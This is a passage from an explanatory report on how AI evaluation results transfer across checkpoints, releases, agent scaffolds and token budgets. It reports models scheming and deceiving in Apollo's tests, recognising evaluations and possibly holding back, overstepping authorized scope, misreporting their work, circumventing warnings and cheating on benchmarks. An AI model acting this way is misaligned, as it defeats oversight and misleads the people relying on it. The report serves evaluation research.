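Anyone relying on the early result alone would have overestimated the released model's scheming under weak prompts by a factor of about two, an error that happened to be on the cautious side. Under strong prompts, the early result would have been about right on average but could have been wrong on any given task. This comparison doesn't justify halving the next early result, because the size of the drop depended on whatever Anthropic did between these two checkpoints.

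Apollo's advice raises a separate problem, because a recommendation can go out of date even when the numbers behind it have not. Apollo thought the early version was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe while scheming. But it advised against deploying the model, publicly or inside Anthropic, mainly because the model schemed far more under strong prompts than any model Apollo had previously seen, schemed at least sometimes on almost every task under weak prompts, and produced more elaborate and more harmful schemes than before.

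The reason based on strong prompts seems to have applied to the released model too, since the pooled rate with those prompts had not changed significantly. The reason based on weak prompts had become much less convincing. Whether the advice still applied to the released model therefore depends on which kind of prompt better resembles real use, and the seven tasks can't show which one does.

By June 2025 Apollo was unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic trained the model, how Anthropic classified the model's risk or which safeguards the product would have. It also found it hard to extrapolate from these artificial tasks to real deployments, and some readers had misunderstood the advice once Anthropic published it. Apollo proposed more precise wording, in which it would warn that everyday users would probably encounter some deception and recommend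 that Anthropic find the cause and do more safety training before deployment. That version is easier to apply to a later checkpoint because it specifies what would have to change.

### Ten runs per checkpoint

Comparisons of capability between checkpoints often use too few runs to support a conclusion. In April and May 2026, AISI reported results for two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the same simulated network attack. One finished the attack in 3 of 10 runs and the other in 6 of 10.

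The apparent doubling, from 3 successes in ten runs to 6 in ten, could easily be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, assumes that the two checkpoints are equally good, so every way of placing the 9 successes among the 20 runs is equally likely. There are 167,960 ways, and in 62,120 of them the split between the two groups of ten is at least as uneven as 3 to 6. The p-value is 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than a third of such experiments.

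These counts alone don't establish that the checkpoints differ or that they are equal. With ten runs each, the better checkpoint would have needed 9 successes against 3 to reach the usual 5% significance level. A 95% interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +60 percentage points, so the results are compatible with anything from a slight decline to a large improvement. If the true rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need between 40 and 50 runs of each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

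For some decisions, the exact success rate hardly matters. Three completed attacks show that a checkpoint can complete the attack, and an attacker who can retry is much more likely to succeed at least once. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three attempts, and one that succeeds 60% of the time has a 94% chance. With ten attempts, both chances exceed 97%. The rate matters more to a defender whose network would detect and block a failed first attempt.

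### From one release to the next

Successive releases differ more than two late checkpoints of one model do, so they give only a rough idea of what further training can do. They are still useful because developers publish more about them and some results get worse from one release to the next.

Jailbreak resistance at OpenAI is one example. OpenAI reported at GPT-6 Astra's launch that the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the next Astra release, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed the regressions mentioned earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, describes an adjustment to both models' refusals of high-risk requests. thezvi quotes this passage and thinks the adjustment partly mitigated the problem.

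The repair created another version of GPT-6.2 Astra, so a jailbreak test from before it does not measure the model that users received. The 91.5% figure for its predecessor does not measure that model either, though the regressions may have appeared on tests other than the cybersecurity set.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes regression testing, which means testing the new model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. This takes little effort and shows whether a known vulnerability has returned, but it can't find an attack that works only on the new version.

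Grading errors can also lower a model's score. GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of jailbreak prompts, though better than an October version of GPT-5 Instant. OpenAI traced some of the errors to the grader, the procedure that judges the answers. The rest appeared to be a real regression on some requests for illicit help. The Thinking variant of GPT-5.2 improved on the same test, so a single score for GPT-5.2 would have hidden that the two variants changed in opposite directions.

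GPT-6.1 showed a similar split in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra*, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.1 Sol tried to get around warnings at a rate of 23.5%, compared with 64.4% for GPT-6 Sol. The failure rate in a safety stress test of computer use fell from 17.4% to 4.3%. But OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, the model was less prone to "laziness" than its predecessor but did not meet OpenAI's standard for staying within its authorized scope or for telling users what work it had done.

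Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described this as a trade-off. A model should keep going when a task gets difficult, but it should stop at the limits its user has set. If she is right, training a model to give up less often can make it overstep those limits more often, and vice versa. A developer that checks only the behavior it meant to improve would then not notice that the other had become worse.

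Capabilities can also change in surprising ways. Despite the small step in version number, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released after it reached the company's own "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to help build better AI. The evidence on biology conflicts. thezvi reports that OpenAI's own tests showed slight regressions at one level of difficulty and slight progress at the next, while two outside evaluators differed, with Sequitur Research finding large improvements and SecureBio finding mixed results. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. That is conjecture, but OpenAI did observe more signs of evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test) than in GPT-6 Astra. The same score may therefore be weaker evidence from the newer model than from the older one.

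### METR's argument for untested versions

All of these comparisons require testing the later version. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, published in November 2025, also supports a claim about models that OpenAI had not yet built.

The argument began with METR's earlier report on GPT-5, which concluded that "incremental development" beyond that model was unlikely to create two dangers: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, and AI that can obtain resources, keep them and run on its own while people try to shut it down. METR defined incremental development as a gain in capability no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, with no risk-relevant change to the model's architecture or to what it can act on.

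METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fitted this definition. Its time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, only a little above GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, and other benchmarks and METR's own impressions also suggested a small gain in capability. But METR saw a flaw in the definition, because someone has to measure how capable a new version is to find out whether the old result covers it. METR decided to define future assessments by inputs instead, such as calendar time or added computing power, which people can observe without testing the new model. The new claim therefore covered the next six months of development.

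To estimate an upper limit on the time horizon over those six months, METR used a bootstrap, which redraws the existing data at random many times to see how much an estimate varies. Each redraw gave a possible growth rate for the time horizons of OpenAI's models and a possible time horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR projected forward at that rate. It started the growth 60 days before the release, in case OpenAI had already been using an equally capable model internally. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections as the limit, which was 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026.

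METR set its upper bound at 20 hours to allow for other ways of doing the calculation. A model at that bound would fail at least half the time on tasks that take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. METR expected the horizon for 80% success to be about a quarter as long, so the model would fail more than one time in five on day-long tasks.

METR argued that such a model would be too unreliable to pose either danger. A tenfold speed-up of research would need almost complete automation, since reading and correcting generated code in detail often takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. An AI running on its own would have to sustain complex operations while people tried to stop it. METR had also found that agents usually do worse in messy real settings than on benchmarks of this kind, which gave its conclusion some extra margin.

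Several steps in this argument depend on OpenAI's assurances, which METR did not verify. OpenAI told METR that the measured capabilities were consistent with the growth in training compute, that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that it had not trained the model in a way that would directly push it to hide misaligned reasoning. OpenAI also said it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR had chosen the 60-day allowance before OpenAI shared anything on the subject. OpenAI later shared confidential information that made METR more confident in the 20-hour bound, but readers cannot examine it.

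The projection's weakest point is probably its condition that OpenAI would make no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough and no unusually large increase in compute. Outsiders may not learn that this condition has failed until the new model arrives. METR acknowledged the problem and hoped to work with developers to catch such changes early. It also noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months.

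Later measurements can check part of the argument. The closest one for an OpenAI model is METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which followed the April release of GPT-5.5. METR gave three estimates, which differ only in how they treat cheating and range from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours. The lowest is below the April ceiling and the other two are far above it. METR considered none of them robust, so they neither confirm nor refute the projection. Even a reliable figure somewhat above 13 hours 25 minutes would not refute it, because this model came after the projection's end date.

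The tasks limit how long a horizon anyone could have confirmed. To estimate this limit, METR imagined an agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problematic tasks, both below the 20-hour bound. If a later model had scored near the top of the same tasks, METR could have concluded that its horizon was long, but would have struggled to tell whether it was above or below the bound.

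With longer tasks, a clear result above the ceiling for the relevant date would show that growth had been faster than METR allowed for. A result below it would support the growth estimate for OpenAI up to that date. Results for another developer's models would be less direct evidence, because METR estimated the growth rate from OpenAI's models. Measuring the horizon cannot show whether 20 hours is the right threshold for concern, or whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

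### How long a margin lasts

A simpler calculation gives a first idea of when a capability result will run out. Let u be the upper estimate of the model's time horizon now, H the horizon at which concern begins and d the time in which horizons double. After a time t, steady growth turns u into u × 2^(t/d). Setting this equal to H and solving for t gives

t = d × log₂(H/u).

The logarithm is the number of doublings between the present estimate and the level of concern. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR's 95% interval ran from 75 to 350 minutes. With u = 350 minutes and H = 20 hours (1,200 minutes), log₂(1,200/350) is about 1.78 doublings. The margin therefore lasts about 7 months at one doubling every four months, or about 158 days at one every 89 days.

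The choice of u matters a great deal. Using METR's best estimate of 162 minutes instead of the upper end of the interval would extend the margin from 7 months to about 11½, but only if the true horizon is not near the top of the interval. The level of concern, H, matters less than people might expect. Raising it from 20 to 40 hours extends the margin by only one doubling, so a long argument over which level is dangerous may change the margin by only four months.

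The formula gives the time from when the developer had a model with horizon u, which may be earlier than the release. With METR's allowance of 60 days, about 5 months remain after release at the slower growth rate and about 98 days at the faster one.

With the 60-day allowance and a four-month doubling time, the formula gives almost 20 hours about five months after the November report, compared with 13 hours 25 minutes in METR's projection. The formula is more pessimistic because it combines the highest plausible starting point with a fast growth rate. METR took a high value from the combined results, and few bootstrap resamples would have had both an extreme starting point and an extreme growth rate. The formula is useful for deciding quickly when to look again, while the bootstrap is better when someone has the data and a retest would be expensive. The formula can't settle the policy dispute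 over how large a margin developers should have to keep.

Growth must also be reasonably smooth. Time horizons come from many tasks, so sudden gains on a few tend to average out, but a single skill may improve suddenly. thezvi describes a huge jump by GPT-6.2 Astra on NanoGPT, a test of how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model, but finds it hard to say whether OpenAI's overall capability index was above its trend. Someone worried about one skill would misjudge how much time they have if they relied on the average.

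The rule does not suit propensities. Developers try to change both capabilities and propensities, but capability gains mostly accumulate from one model to the next, while propensities go up and down. Jailbreak resistance rose from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then fell in some respects in GPT-6.2 Astra. Apollo's comparison shows how little a doubling time would mean here. Extrapolating from the fall in scheming under weak prompts would suggest that it halves with each round of training and will soon be negligible, but the same calculation for strong prompts gives no clear trend.

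A propensity doesn't need months to change, either. The warning-circumvention rate fell by about 41 percentage points between GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. That was an improvement, but an increase of the same size would use up almost any safety margin. For propensities, what the developer has changed matters more than how much time has passed, which is only a reason to check for changes.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its test results

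Developers often run the same evaluations on many snapshots during training and use the results to decide what to train next and which snapshot to release. A critic of Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 argued that this weakens the evidence, because if a developer keeps training until enough tests come out well, the released version is bound to pass, whatever else is true of it.

The critic described two kinds of misaligned model that would pass the tests. One has learned to behave well in the situations the tests cover but behaves as before elsewhere. The other detects that it is being tested and behaves well until it is released.

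Part of the problem is luck. Suppose ten checkpoints all deceive in exactly 10% of cases, and the developer measures each with 100 runs. The measured rates will scatter around 10% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The lowest of the ten will usually be about 5 or 6%, so a developer that picks this checkpoint and publishes its score will understate the true rate by almost half. The developer can easily correct this by running the test again on the chosen checkpoint, because the new runs will on average give the true 10%.

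Luck also affects tests that a model either passes or fails. Suppose that a sound checkpoint passes 95% of the time and a bad one 5%. If half of the checkpoints are sound, only 5% of those that pass are bad. If one in a hundred is sound, 84% of those that pass are bad, even though the test is just as accurate. A sequence of nine failures and then a pass is about 35 times as likely in the second case as in the first. (This calculation treats checkpoints as independent, but real ones share most of their training.) A reader who sees only the final pass doesn't know which case applies, so the earlier failures belong in the system card.

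Repeating the tests won't show whether training has fitted the model to them, because a checkpoint that has learned to behave well in certain scenarios will get good results in them every time. To detect this, the developer needs scenarios that played no part in training or in the choice of checkpoint, and that differ enough from the old ones that the learned behavior doesn't extend to them.

Members of the team that assessed Claude Opus 4 replied that the critic had misdescribed their practice. Much of their testing was adaptive, with people and automated tools looking for new ways to make the model misbehave, so there was no fixed list of questions for the model to learn. They did train directly for some ordinary behaviors, such as refusing harmful requests, but one of them did not think Anthropic had repeatedly adjusted this model to do well on the alignment assessment.

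The same team member conceded that the objection still applies to adaptive testing. A developer could train a model until its best testers no longer found any problems, which would again select for a model that gets past those testers. This would be harder than passing a fixed list, so adaptive testing partly answers the objection, but less so for a model that is good at recognising tests.

Another team member said the rule was to continue until the team was reasonably confident that no remaining problem was serious enough to justify delaying the launch. When a test had strongly influenced training, the team gave more attention to other tests. It did not keep the two groups completely separate, and it did not deliberately save any test for the end.

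He also saw the early snapshots as evidence in the model's favor, because the team had looked at several stages of training and a model hiding bad intentions would probably have slipped at one of them, perhaps by misbehaving only in the most realistic tests. This argument is a good reason to test early checkpoints even when nobody plans to release them. It is less persuasive if the model became good at recognizing tests before it acquired the bad tendency, and outsiders can weigh it only if the developer publishes the early results.

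The team's broadest reply was that the alignment assessment was never meant to prove the model safe. One member said the case for release depended on Claude Opus 4 being unable to cause a catastrophe even if it tried, together with protections against misuse. This argument relies more on capability results than on propensity results, and selection for good behavior affects capability results much less. It works only while capabilities are low enough and if the model did not underperform on the capability tests.

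The objection also applies to Apollo's comparison. Apollo had described its scheming tests in a paper in December 2024, and Anthropic had Apollo's findings on the early snapshot before it released the final one. Apollo did not know how Anthropic had trained the model. The fall in scheming under weak prompts may reflect a general change in the model or a change mostly limited to scenarios like these. Apollo was building a larger set of tests that might have helped distinguish the two, but the tests were not ready in time for the early snapshot.

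Developers could hold back some tests and run them only once, on the checkpoint they intend to release. If the model passes, the result is free of selection effects. If it fails, the developer will try to fix the fault, so the test will have shaped the model and someone will have to write a new one. Developers that find the most problems will therefore use up their held-back tests fastest.

When a system card reports only the final passing result, a reader should ask how many checkpoints the developer tested, how many failed and what it did with the failures.

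## Carrying capability scores to other agent scaffolds, tools and compute budgets

Even when a product uses the same weights an evaluator tested, it usually runs them in a different scaffold, with different tools and a different compute budget. In one recent case, a second scaffold raised a model's best score on the same test from 62.7% to 99.9%.

### How a scaffold changes a score

An agent works in a loop, and every part of that loop can change the score. The scaffold sends the model the task and a record of the run so far. The model replies with reasoning and usually a tool call, such as a shell command. The scaffold executes the call, adds the output to the record and sends everything back. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or reaches a limit.

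A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and during a run it has no other memory. When the record of a long task exceeds this limit, the scaffold has to shorten it, by dropping the oldest messages or replacing them with a summary (called compaction). The scaffold can also keep or discard the private reasoning the model wrote before each action. If it discards the reasoning, the model has to work out its plan again at every step.

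Scaffolds also differ in their tools. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark paper, compares mini-swe-agent with two other scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent provides only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and don't have this time limit. Extra tools don't always help. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) lists a case from the software company Vercel in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%.

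Errors are common, so it matters how a scaffold handles them. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, analysed the logs of agents on three benchmarks. On two of these, almost every run included a failed tool call. Agents that repaired an error during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, since easier tasks may also be easier to recover on, but an agent can't recover if its scaffold ends the run at the first error. In about 40% of failed tasks, agents had met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. Such obstacles lower the score even when the model made no mistake.

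Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let models submit answers repeatedly within a run and counted the best one. This raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and by 17 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, compared with counting only the first answer. The gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 25 points when the scaffold gave feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9 points without that feedback.

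Few users have an answer key, so the exam score with feedback is a poor guide to ordinary use. Feedback is more realistic in hacking, where an attacker can see whether an attack worked. Even without feedback, counting the best answer overstates how well the system would serve a user, who would not know which answer was best. When McFadyen and colleagues counted the first or last answer instead, success rates fell on most of the benchmarks.

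### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who tried the same games. In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on its semi-private games in two harnesses and reported the score and total cost at each reasoning effort in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

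| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Rounded cost, Standard | Rounded cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

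In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction when the conversation gets long. Both harnesses used the same games and model weights.

In July, OpenAI investigated why an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored low on ARC-AGI-3 (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again at every move and gradually lost the record of its own moves. With retained reasoning and compaction, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens.

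OpenAI had an interest in a higher score for its own model, but ARC Prize later tested Astra independently of OpenAI and found a larger gap.

The two headline figures for Astra come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them is 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high. The effect of effort also depends on the harness. Raising effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness, but the scores at all six settings in the Provider Adapter harness are within about 3 points of each other. Someone who saw only the Standard results would conclude that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play these games well.

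The higher-scoring harness, the Provider Adapter, also used 49% fewer tokens in total on games that both harnesses solved at the same effort setting.

The Standard figure is useful for comparing models from different developers because every model gets the same minimal interface. It is also the better guide to performance in an application that keeps only the model's visible notes. The Provider Adapter figure shows Astra's performance with its developer's own context management. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in ChatGPT and Codex, so this figure is probably closer to how those products would perform on such games.

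According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, and TNW's own launch coverage repeated it. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7% on the same harness.

No conversion factor can correct this kind of comparison. The two settings raised Sol's score by 25 points, nearly tripling it. Adding 25 points to Astra's 62.7% would predict about 88%, and tripling it would predict an impossible 188%. The only way to learn Astra's score in the second harness was to run it there.

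### Developers' own scaffolds in METR's tests

Despite the ARC-AGI-3 result, a model may not always do best in its developer's setup. In METR's evaluation, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own scaffold but less than an hour in OpenAI's Codex. Differences between the two task sets may explain part of the gap, though METR considered them reasonably comparable. METR suspects that OpenAI designed Codex for somewhat different workflows.

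METR also tried a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, which again seemed to do worse than METR's main scaffold. Compaction had helped on ARC-AGI-3, but there it replaced a harness that deleted old messages. METR's main scaffold was stronger than that harness, and METR had spent much more time improving it.

For this model and these tasks, the product's own scaffold was the weaker one, so a test in Codex alone would have badly underestimated what the model could do.

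METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) repeated the check with other models. It compared each developer's coding scaffold with a general one, which was the simple ReAct loop for Claude Opus 4.5 and Triframe for GPT-5. Before each action, Triframe has one copy of the model give advice, several copies propose actions and several more rate the proposals.

METR resampled its data many times to compare scaffolds. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR concluded only that the choice of scaffold doesn't make a huge difference for these models, and the results do not establish that the scaffolds are equivalent.

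The transcripts suggest why the products did no better. In many runs, GPT-5 in Codex ended by offering more help, although no user was present. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of a four-step plan, and submitted it anyway. Developers build these scaffolds mainly for people who check the work as it proceeds, whereas METR's agents worked alone. The results may therefore underestimate what a programmer can do with Codex.

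Technical faults can also look like differences between scaffolds. METR's scoring code rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks, and METR noticed this only by reading failed runs. METR also gave Claude Code four times as many tokens to check whether the original limit had held it back, and the preliminary estimate barely changed.

### How much the choice of scaffold usually matters

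Studies that test several models with several scaffolds give an idea of how much scores normally vary with the scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using more than one scaffold on some of them. Scaffolds built for one kind of task usually did better than a general-purpose one. They did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing research papers, and in 11 of 12 on one about fixing software.

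The best scaffold also depended on the model. In a benchmark of tasks on live websites, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. So a scaffold that improves one company's model may not improve another's.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) reanalysed this leaderboard and 13 other benchmarks to find out which of its rankings would hold up under new conditions. They rate reliability from 0 to 1, where 1 means that differences between the things being ranked account for all the variation that could affect the order. Rankings of complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, had reliabilities of at least 0.94. For models considered apart from their scaffolds, reliability ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, depending on the benchmark.

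Adding more tasks does little to fix this. Let V be the variance between models' true abilities and W the variance that comes from particular models suiting particular scaffolds. With n scaffolds and an unlimited number of tasks, the reliability of a model ranking is at most

V / (V + W/n).

If V and W are equal and the benchmark uses two scaffolds, the limit is 1/(1 + ½), or about 0.67. Testing in four scaffolds would raise it to 0.8. On the real leaderboard, Hardy and colleagues estimate that even infinitely many tasks would add no more than about 0.10, but most of the leaderboard's benchmarks had only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates of W are uncertain. The ranking is a good guide for a buyer if the product uses the same model in the same scaffold, but it may be a poor one after the vendor replaces the scaffold.

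*SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives the strongest evidence that scaffolds matter little. It reports a test of three open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) in three scaffolds on 642 coding tasks. The scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the task explained 32%.

These percentages understate the scaffold's importance because variance is in squared units. The share of variance due to models was nine times the share due to scaffolds, so typical differences between models were about three times those between scaffolds. If roughly half of all attempts succeeded, 0.3% corresponds to a typical scaffold effect of just under 3 percentage points. The model Inkling scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower in one scaffold than in the other two. These effects, measured with three general coding scaffolds and recent models, are still small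 compared with those on ARC-AGI-3.

The choice of scaffold may affect scores less as coding models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published scores on a set of real software problems. Across scaffolds, GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% to 38.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, but Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 together range only from 73.2% to 77.6%. This is weak evidence of a trend, because the Opus range combines two models and different teams produced the scores. High scores also leave less room for a better scaffold to help, so scaffolds may still make a large difference on harder tasks.

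Small tests can exaggerate scaffold effects. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing only the scaffold lowered GPT-4o's score from 66.7% to 40.0% on simulated customer-service tasks. The test had only 15 tasks, so the drop amounts to four tasks, and it was the largest change among the three models tested.

### Scores and token budgets

An evaluator who stops runs at a fixed number of tokens counts unfinished attempts as failures, which lowers scores on the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the fewest tokens an agent used to complete each of nearly 300 cybersecurity and software tasks with the time a skilled person needs. A task that takes a person one minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, and a one-hour task takes millions. A low limit therefore makes a model look unable to do long tasks even if it could complete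 them with more tokens.

The simulated 32-step network attack, for example, would take a human expert about 20 hours by AISI's estimate. No model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so an evaluator with a limit of 10 million would have reported that none could do it.

Raising the token limit also had a large effect on AISI's shorter hacking tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests run with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. Recent models could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically allow, and about 8% of AISI's tasks were solvable only after the limit rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less, so a limit that was adequate for last year's model may be too low for this year's.

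AISI found that success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. If s is the success rate at a budget b, k the gain per doubling and b₀ the budget already tested, then

s(b) ≈ s(b₀) + k × log₂(b/b₀).

AISI suggests that a model with 5% success at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in budget, or about 4.6 doublings, so k would be about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, and a test that stopped at 10 million tokens would have measured between 17 and 18%. The formula works only while the success rate keeps rising with budget, so it is safer for estimating results between tested budgets than beyond them. Runs with a limit of 50 million tokens were also affordable, costing about $10 on average and never more than $60.

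Time horizons also depend on the token budget. For the best recent models on AISI's hacking tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The 14-hour figure is less certain because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours, according to AISI. Taken at face value, the increase is about 2.8 doublings. At AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling, the larger budget alone would use up more than a year of safety margin.

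More tokens don't help everywhere. McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, all in one scaffold.

| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | Raised limit | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
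| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varies a lot between models. The TerminalBench gain is larger than it looks, because the limit rose by only slightly more than a third. At that rate, a tenfold rise would add about 9 points. HealthBench is the clearest case of extra tokens making almost no difference, since its limit rose more than six-hundredfold.

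If the evaluator published scores at several token budgets, a reader can check whether the score was still rising at the largest one. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain over the last doubling by log₁₀ 2 (about 0.3) to get the gain per tenfold increase, and call growth weak if the result is below 1 point. A model that went from 40% at 5 million tokens to 42% at 10 million was still gaining at 6.6 points per tenfold increase, so 42% is not its ceiling. On TerminalBench and AISI's hacking tasks, every model tested was still above the 1-point threshold at the highest token limit.

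A flat curve is more reassuring, but only for the scaffold that produced it. The modest gains METR saw beyond 5 million tokens suggest that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have improved little by running longer in METR's scaffold. They don't show how well the model would have performed with the same number of tokens in a scaffold with better tools.

### What a low score rules out

A low score puts an upper limit on a deployed system's performance only if its scaffold, tools and compute budget are no better than the evaluator's. Suppose a model completes 20% of a set of hacking tasks with 2 million tokens. If the deployed system uses the same scaffold with 1 million tokens, 20% is a reasonable upper estimate for similar tasks, apart from measurement error. If the deployed system keeps more of its reasoning in context, has better tools or can use 50 million tokens, the test result doesn't limit how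 high it could score.

A claim that another scaffold is no better than the one tested has to hold for the specific model and work in question. Codex did worse than METR's scaffold on METR's tasks, even though it is a polished commercial product. Without a direct comparison, anyone judging whether a score carries over should assume that a different scaffold might be better.

The elicitation gap is the difference between the best score an evaluator obtained and the best score anyone could obtain from the same weights. Nobody can measure it fully, because that would require trying every possible scaffold. It can also widen after the test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) reviewed improvements such as better prompts, tools and scaffolds, and expressed each as a compute-equivalent gain, the extra training compute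 that would have raised the score by the same amount. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase.

Those multiples come from much weaker models and should not be applied to current ones. But the review found that such improvements are cheap to develop and that many people could make them. An upper estimate from an old test can therefore become too low even if the developer has not changed the weights.

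Someone worried about misuse should use the highest credible score from any scaffold an attacker could build or buy. A company that wants to know whether an agent can handle its bookkeeping should test the agent in the scaffold the company will use, because a high score in another scaffold may not carry over.

A scaffold can also produce a high score that doesn't reflect ability. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one official customer-service scaffold after finding that its built-in examples included tasks from the benchmark. METR believes a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats. This is a serious problem for a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended mostly on how METR counted cheating.

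### What the EU code asks for

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. Appendix 3.2 of that chapter, as summarised by Future of Life Institute, requires signatories to elicit a model's capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model during the test. The methods must match what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These methods can include adjusting compute, rate limits, scaffolding, tools, prompts and fine-tuning.

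A single test may not match both misusers and ordinary users. A well-funded attacker might use 50 million tokens per attempt in a custom scaffold, while an ordinary customer uses the product without modifying it. A developer would then need labelled results from both setups, much as ARC Prize now publishes two figures for each model.

The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had reported about their elicitation methods for one model each. Anthropic reported testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cybersecurity with flexible token limits and automatic summaries, and testing versions without refusal training on biological and similar weapons. Google DeepMind gave Gemini 2.5 Pro between 10 and 50 attempts at cybersecurity tasks. For GPT-5, OpenAI allowed 12 attempts at hacking challenges and used custom training, scaffolds and prompts "where relevant", but did not specify in its system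 card which evaluations used which. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud.

The five companies may have done such work without publishing it. But when a low score is published without the scaffold, the number of attempts or the token limit, readers can't tell which deployed systems it covers and should not treat it as an upper limit for any of them.

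## Carrying safety scores to other agent scaffolds and system prompts

Unlike a success on a capability test, a safety score gives no lower bound on how the same model will do in another scaffold. The model may refuse more or less often there, and adding a few sentences to the system prompt can change its score by tens of points.

### Three scaffolds and 60,112 answers

Gringras measured how scaffolds change safety scores by asking six models the same questions, both directly and through three scaffolds. He publicly registered his hypotheses and main analysis before collecting the data, and lists where he later departed from that plan.

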